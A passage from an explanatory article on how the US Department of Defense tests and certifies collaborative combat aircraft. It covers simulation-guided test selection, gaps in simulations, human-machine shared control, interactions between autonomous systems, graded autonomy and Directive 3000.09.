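The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook recommends a way to test systems like these when the full state space is too large to cover. Testers begin with one component, such as the software that recognises aircraft in a camera image, and run it through a very large number of fast, simplified simulations. They use the results to choose a small number of slower, more realistic tests, then repeat the process with more components and harder conditions.

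In a hypothetical example, a CCA has lost sight of the fighter it accompanies and must rejoin it. Ten factors with four levels each give 1,048,576 combinations, and a computing cluster simulates them all. The aircraft rejoins easily in about 800,000 and fails in about 150,000. In the remaining 100,000 or so, small changes determine whether it succeeds.

The testers set aside the easy successes and the certain failures. The Department of Defense reasons that a test with a known result provides little evidence, so expensive tests should focus on conditions where the result is uncertain. From the 100,000 uncertain cases, the testers might choose 500 for a simulator that runs the software in real time on the aircraft's own computer. This stage checks whether the software makes decisions quickly enough, which a faster simulation cannot show. The testers then choose 20 cases to fly.

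Some flights can combine a real aircraft with simulated opponents, as in the CCA missile tests. Others take place on a closed range where the testers control everything the aircraft meets. Finally, ordinary crews use the aircraft in a realistic exercise. Before that exercise, human operators should join the tests in a simulator so that testers can see whether they trust the aircraft too much or too little.

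If the flights match the simulations, the testers widen the next round, perhaps by adding a second CCA. If not, the simulation is probably wrong. For example, the real aircraft might take longer to rejoin than predicted because the model underestimated the drag of an external missile. Engineers then correct the drag and rerun the million simulations. Some of the easy successes may become uncertain, and the testers choose new cases from among those.

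After the last round, the test team combines all the evidence into an assurance case for the official who decides on certification. The Department of Defense acknowledges that the process takes considerable expertise, staff and equipment, but expects it to save money by avoiding unnecessary full-scale tests.

This is a sensible way to use 20 flights. If the testers chose flights at random, about 15 would be easy successes and three would be certain failures, leaving two for the cases where they have most to learn. But the method depends on the simulation sorting the cases correctly.

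### When the simulation leaves something out

If a condition missing from the simulation turns up during a live test, the result will probably differ from the prediction, and the testers can try to find out why. In the example, testers found the extra drag this way. An omission is more dangerous when it makes a whole region look safe, because testers then have little reason to fly there.

The April crash suggests how this could happen, although General Atomics does not say in its account that it did. A simulator and an autopilot could both take the aircraft's centre of gravity from the same incorrect table. The autopilot's calculations would then always match the simulated aircraft's behaviour, so every simulated take-off would succeed, and running more simulations would not reveal the error. The testers would class ordinary take-offs as certain successes and save their flights for strong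 crosswinds.

Suppose an omission like this means that 2 per cent of the 800,000 easy successes, or 16,000 combinations, would be failures. Twenty flights chosen only from the uncertain cases would sample none of them. If the testers also flew 20 cases chosen at random from the supposed successes, they would have about a one in three chance of finding at least one failure. They would need about 150 such flights for a 95 per cent chance.

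Even those flights would help only if they reproduced the missing condition. Testers who randomize ten listed factors cannot deliberately vary an eleventh that is not listed. Unlisted factors are more likely to vary if testers use several locations, with different aircraft and crews, or add a second simulator whose developers did not copy their assumptions from the first.

To help guard against omissions, the guidebook recommends repeated adversarial tests and continued in-service checks that real conditions still fit the models. The in-service checks can find a missing condition only after the aircraft has met it, and a CCA has no safety pilot to handle that first encounter.

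### Sharing decisions with a pilot

Sparrow and colleagues argue that the state space grows even faster when a human and a machine share perception, reasoning and the choice of action. Keeping a human operator in charge may therefore not make collaborative combat aircraft easier to certify, even though pilots reduced the testing needed for naval helicopters and civil aircraft by handling situations the tests left out.

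Adding a human operator to a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) multiplies the number of possible situations. Suppose a CCA working alone can meet 1,000 relevant situations. Its operator may be attentive, busy or out of contact, and may be right or wrong about what the aircraft is doing. These possibilities combine into six human conditions, which raise the total to 6,000. If perception, reasoning and the choice of action can each be assigned to either the human or the machine, there are eight ways to divide the work, and the total reaches 48,000. Over two successive moments, the aircraft alone has a million possible sequences of situations, while the team has about 2.3 billion.

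The timing of their exchanges adds more, because an operator might approve a manoeuvre just after the aircraft has abandoned it, much as Remote Agent's two threads missed each other's messages. People also change how they supervise a machine as they gain or lose trust in it, so the same request may get a different response after a week of good flights. Sparrow and colleagues estimate that timing and psychology make it orders of magnitude harder to show that a team is dependable.

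Both accounts of the human's effect can be right. A human operator reduces the testing needed when the division of work is clear and the authorities already have reason to trust the human's part. The states multiply when responsibility moves back and forth between human and machine, and each one's decisions depend on what the other has just done. Sparrow and colleagues found no theory that designers could use to arrange this sharing, and concluded that developers would have to experiment early with real operators and record the decisions of both the people and the machines.

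Under the Air Force's rule on weapons, the decision to release a missile always stays with a human. Testers therefore have to prove that the software never fires without permission, rather than that it would always choose a lawful target. This requirement is much narrower and easier to check.

But a pilot's permission can cover more than one decision. General Dale White, who manages major weapons programmes for the Pentagon, said the tests show that a CCA can "execute the weapon employment sequence autonomously within pilot-defined parameters". The software has little left to decide if the pilot has picked out one enemy aircraft. But if the parameters allow it to attack any hostile aircraft in an area, it has to identify which aircraft are hostile, and testers have to examine how it does so.

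The human check is also weaker if the operator sees the target only through the CCA's sensors. If the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy and reports it with high confidence, a busy fighter pilot may have no other information to check the report against. Testers would need to measure how often operators reject bad recommendations, as well as confirm that the aircraft waits for an answer. Those tests would need to include every signal the operator receives in flight, which Boeing's simulator tests of MCAS did not.

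### Interactions between uncrewed systems

A battlefield may contain many autonomous systems from different manufacturers. *Lessons in Learning* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argues that testing each system alone will miss dangers that arise when the systems interact.

Its opening example is set in a fictional war in 2035. A commander sends two armed drones to inspect and attack what looks like an enemy tank. One identifies it as a tank, and the other, with equal confidence, identifies it as a friendly personnel carrier. Enemy jamming prevents them from consulting a human, and their batteries are running low. Each drone's recognition software may have passed every test, but nobody has specified what the drones should do when their identifications conflict.

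Human operators limit such conflicts by learning the same procedures, so two pilots who have never met can share airspace. CNAS recommends similar behavioural standards for autonomous systems, such as rules for keeping clear of each other's movements and weapons. The CCA programme's common architecture solves part of this problem by making software easier to connect, but systems that exchange messages perfectly can still follow incompatible rules about who gives way.

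The number of combinations again grows quickly. Ten types of system form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A change to one type affects nine of those pairs and 36 of the groups. With a shared standard, testers would still need to test the types together, but they could check each type against the standard first and concentrate on the cases it does not cover.

CNAS's earlier report *Safe and Effective* (2025) recommends that the Pentagon give developers and testers common, validated simulation tools. This would avoid duplicated work and make it easier to test different manufacturers' systems together. The drawback resembles the problem with separately written software. If every manufacturer uses the same simulator, a condition missing from it may be missing from everyone's tests, so independent live tests would become more important.

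The same report notes that losing an uncrewed aircraft poses a different risk to human life from losing a crewed one, and recommends changing test safety rules accordingly. In the YFQ-42A crash, testers lost one aircraft but learned about a serious fault without risking a pilot's life. With suitable precautions for people on the ground, they can deliberately explore conditions that would be too dangerous with a pilot aboard, including some that the simulations may have gotten wrong.

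### Limited use before full approval

Some autonomous systems are too dangerous to test fully in the air and too complicated to simulate convincingly. They could enter service with *graded autonomy*, starting with limited tasks under close supervision and gaining authority as evidence accumulates. This resembles the stepwise licences that Tate and colleagues proposed. Built-in recorders would collect data during exercises and missions, including what the aircraft perceived and why it chose an action.

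The first CCAs could follow this course, because they already combine automated flying with human control of weapons. If 150 of them each flew 200 hours a year, they would accumulate 30,000 hours annually. A year without a particular kind of failure would be enough evidence to put the rate of that failure below one in 10,000 hours in similar use. A test programme could not easily match that many hours. But most of them would come from closely supervised peacetime flights, so they would provide much less evidence of how the aircraft would behave against an enemy that was jamming the link to the operator.

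Each increase in the aircraft's authority also changes the system under test. If operators corrected one decision in every thousand during the first stage, those corrections might make the overall record look excellent. The recorders therefore need to capture what the aircraft would have done without correction. Otherwise, the Air Force could use a good record for the human and machine together as evidence of how the machine performs alone.

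Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 governs autonomy in American weapons. Its January 2023 version requires rigorous verification and validation, followed by realistic developmental and operational tests. A weapon must work as expected against adversaries who adapt to it. It must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. If the system changes after testing, including through machine learning, it must undergo appropriate tests again.

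The directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum share of the state space to be tested, so testers and officials have to decide what counts as realistic and how much evidence is enough. Senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. A semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets a human has selected, is exempt from that review if it has no mode in which it can select targets itself. The meaning of "pilot-defined parameters" could therefore affect how much outside scrutiny a CCA receives.

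That scrutiny requires enough staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon office that oversees operational testing to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size. He said a review had found that some of its work was redundant. Two months earlier, Jack Shanahan, the Pentagon's first AI chief, had warned that competition with China might lead the department to neglect testing. He said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics* that if systems went into service too quickly, their faults would emerge on the battlefield.

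The cut left fewer people outside the programmes to ask how a simulation was built and which conditions the testers had excluded because they judged them safe. It did not stop work on the CCAs, because the armed services carry out most tests themselves.
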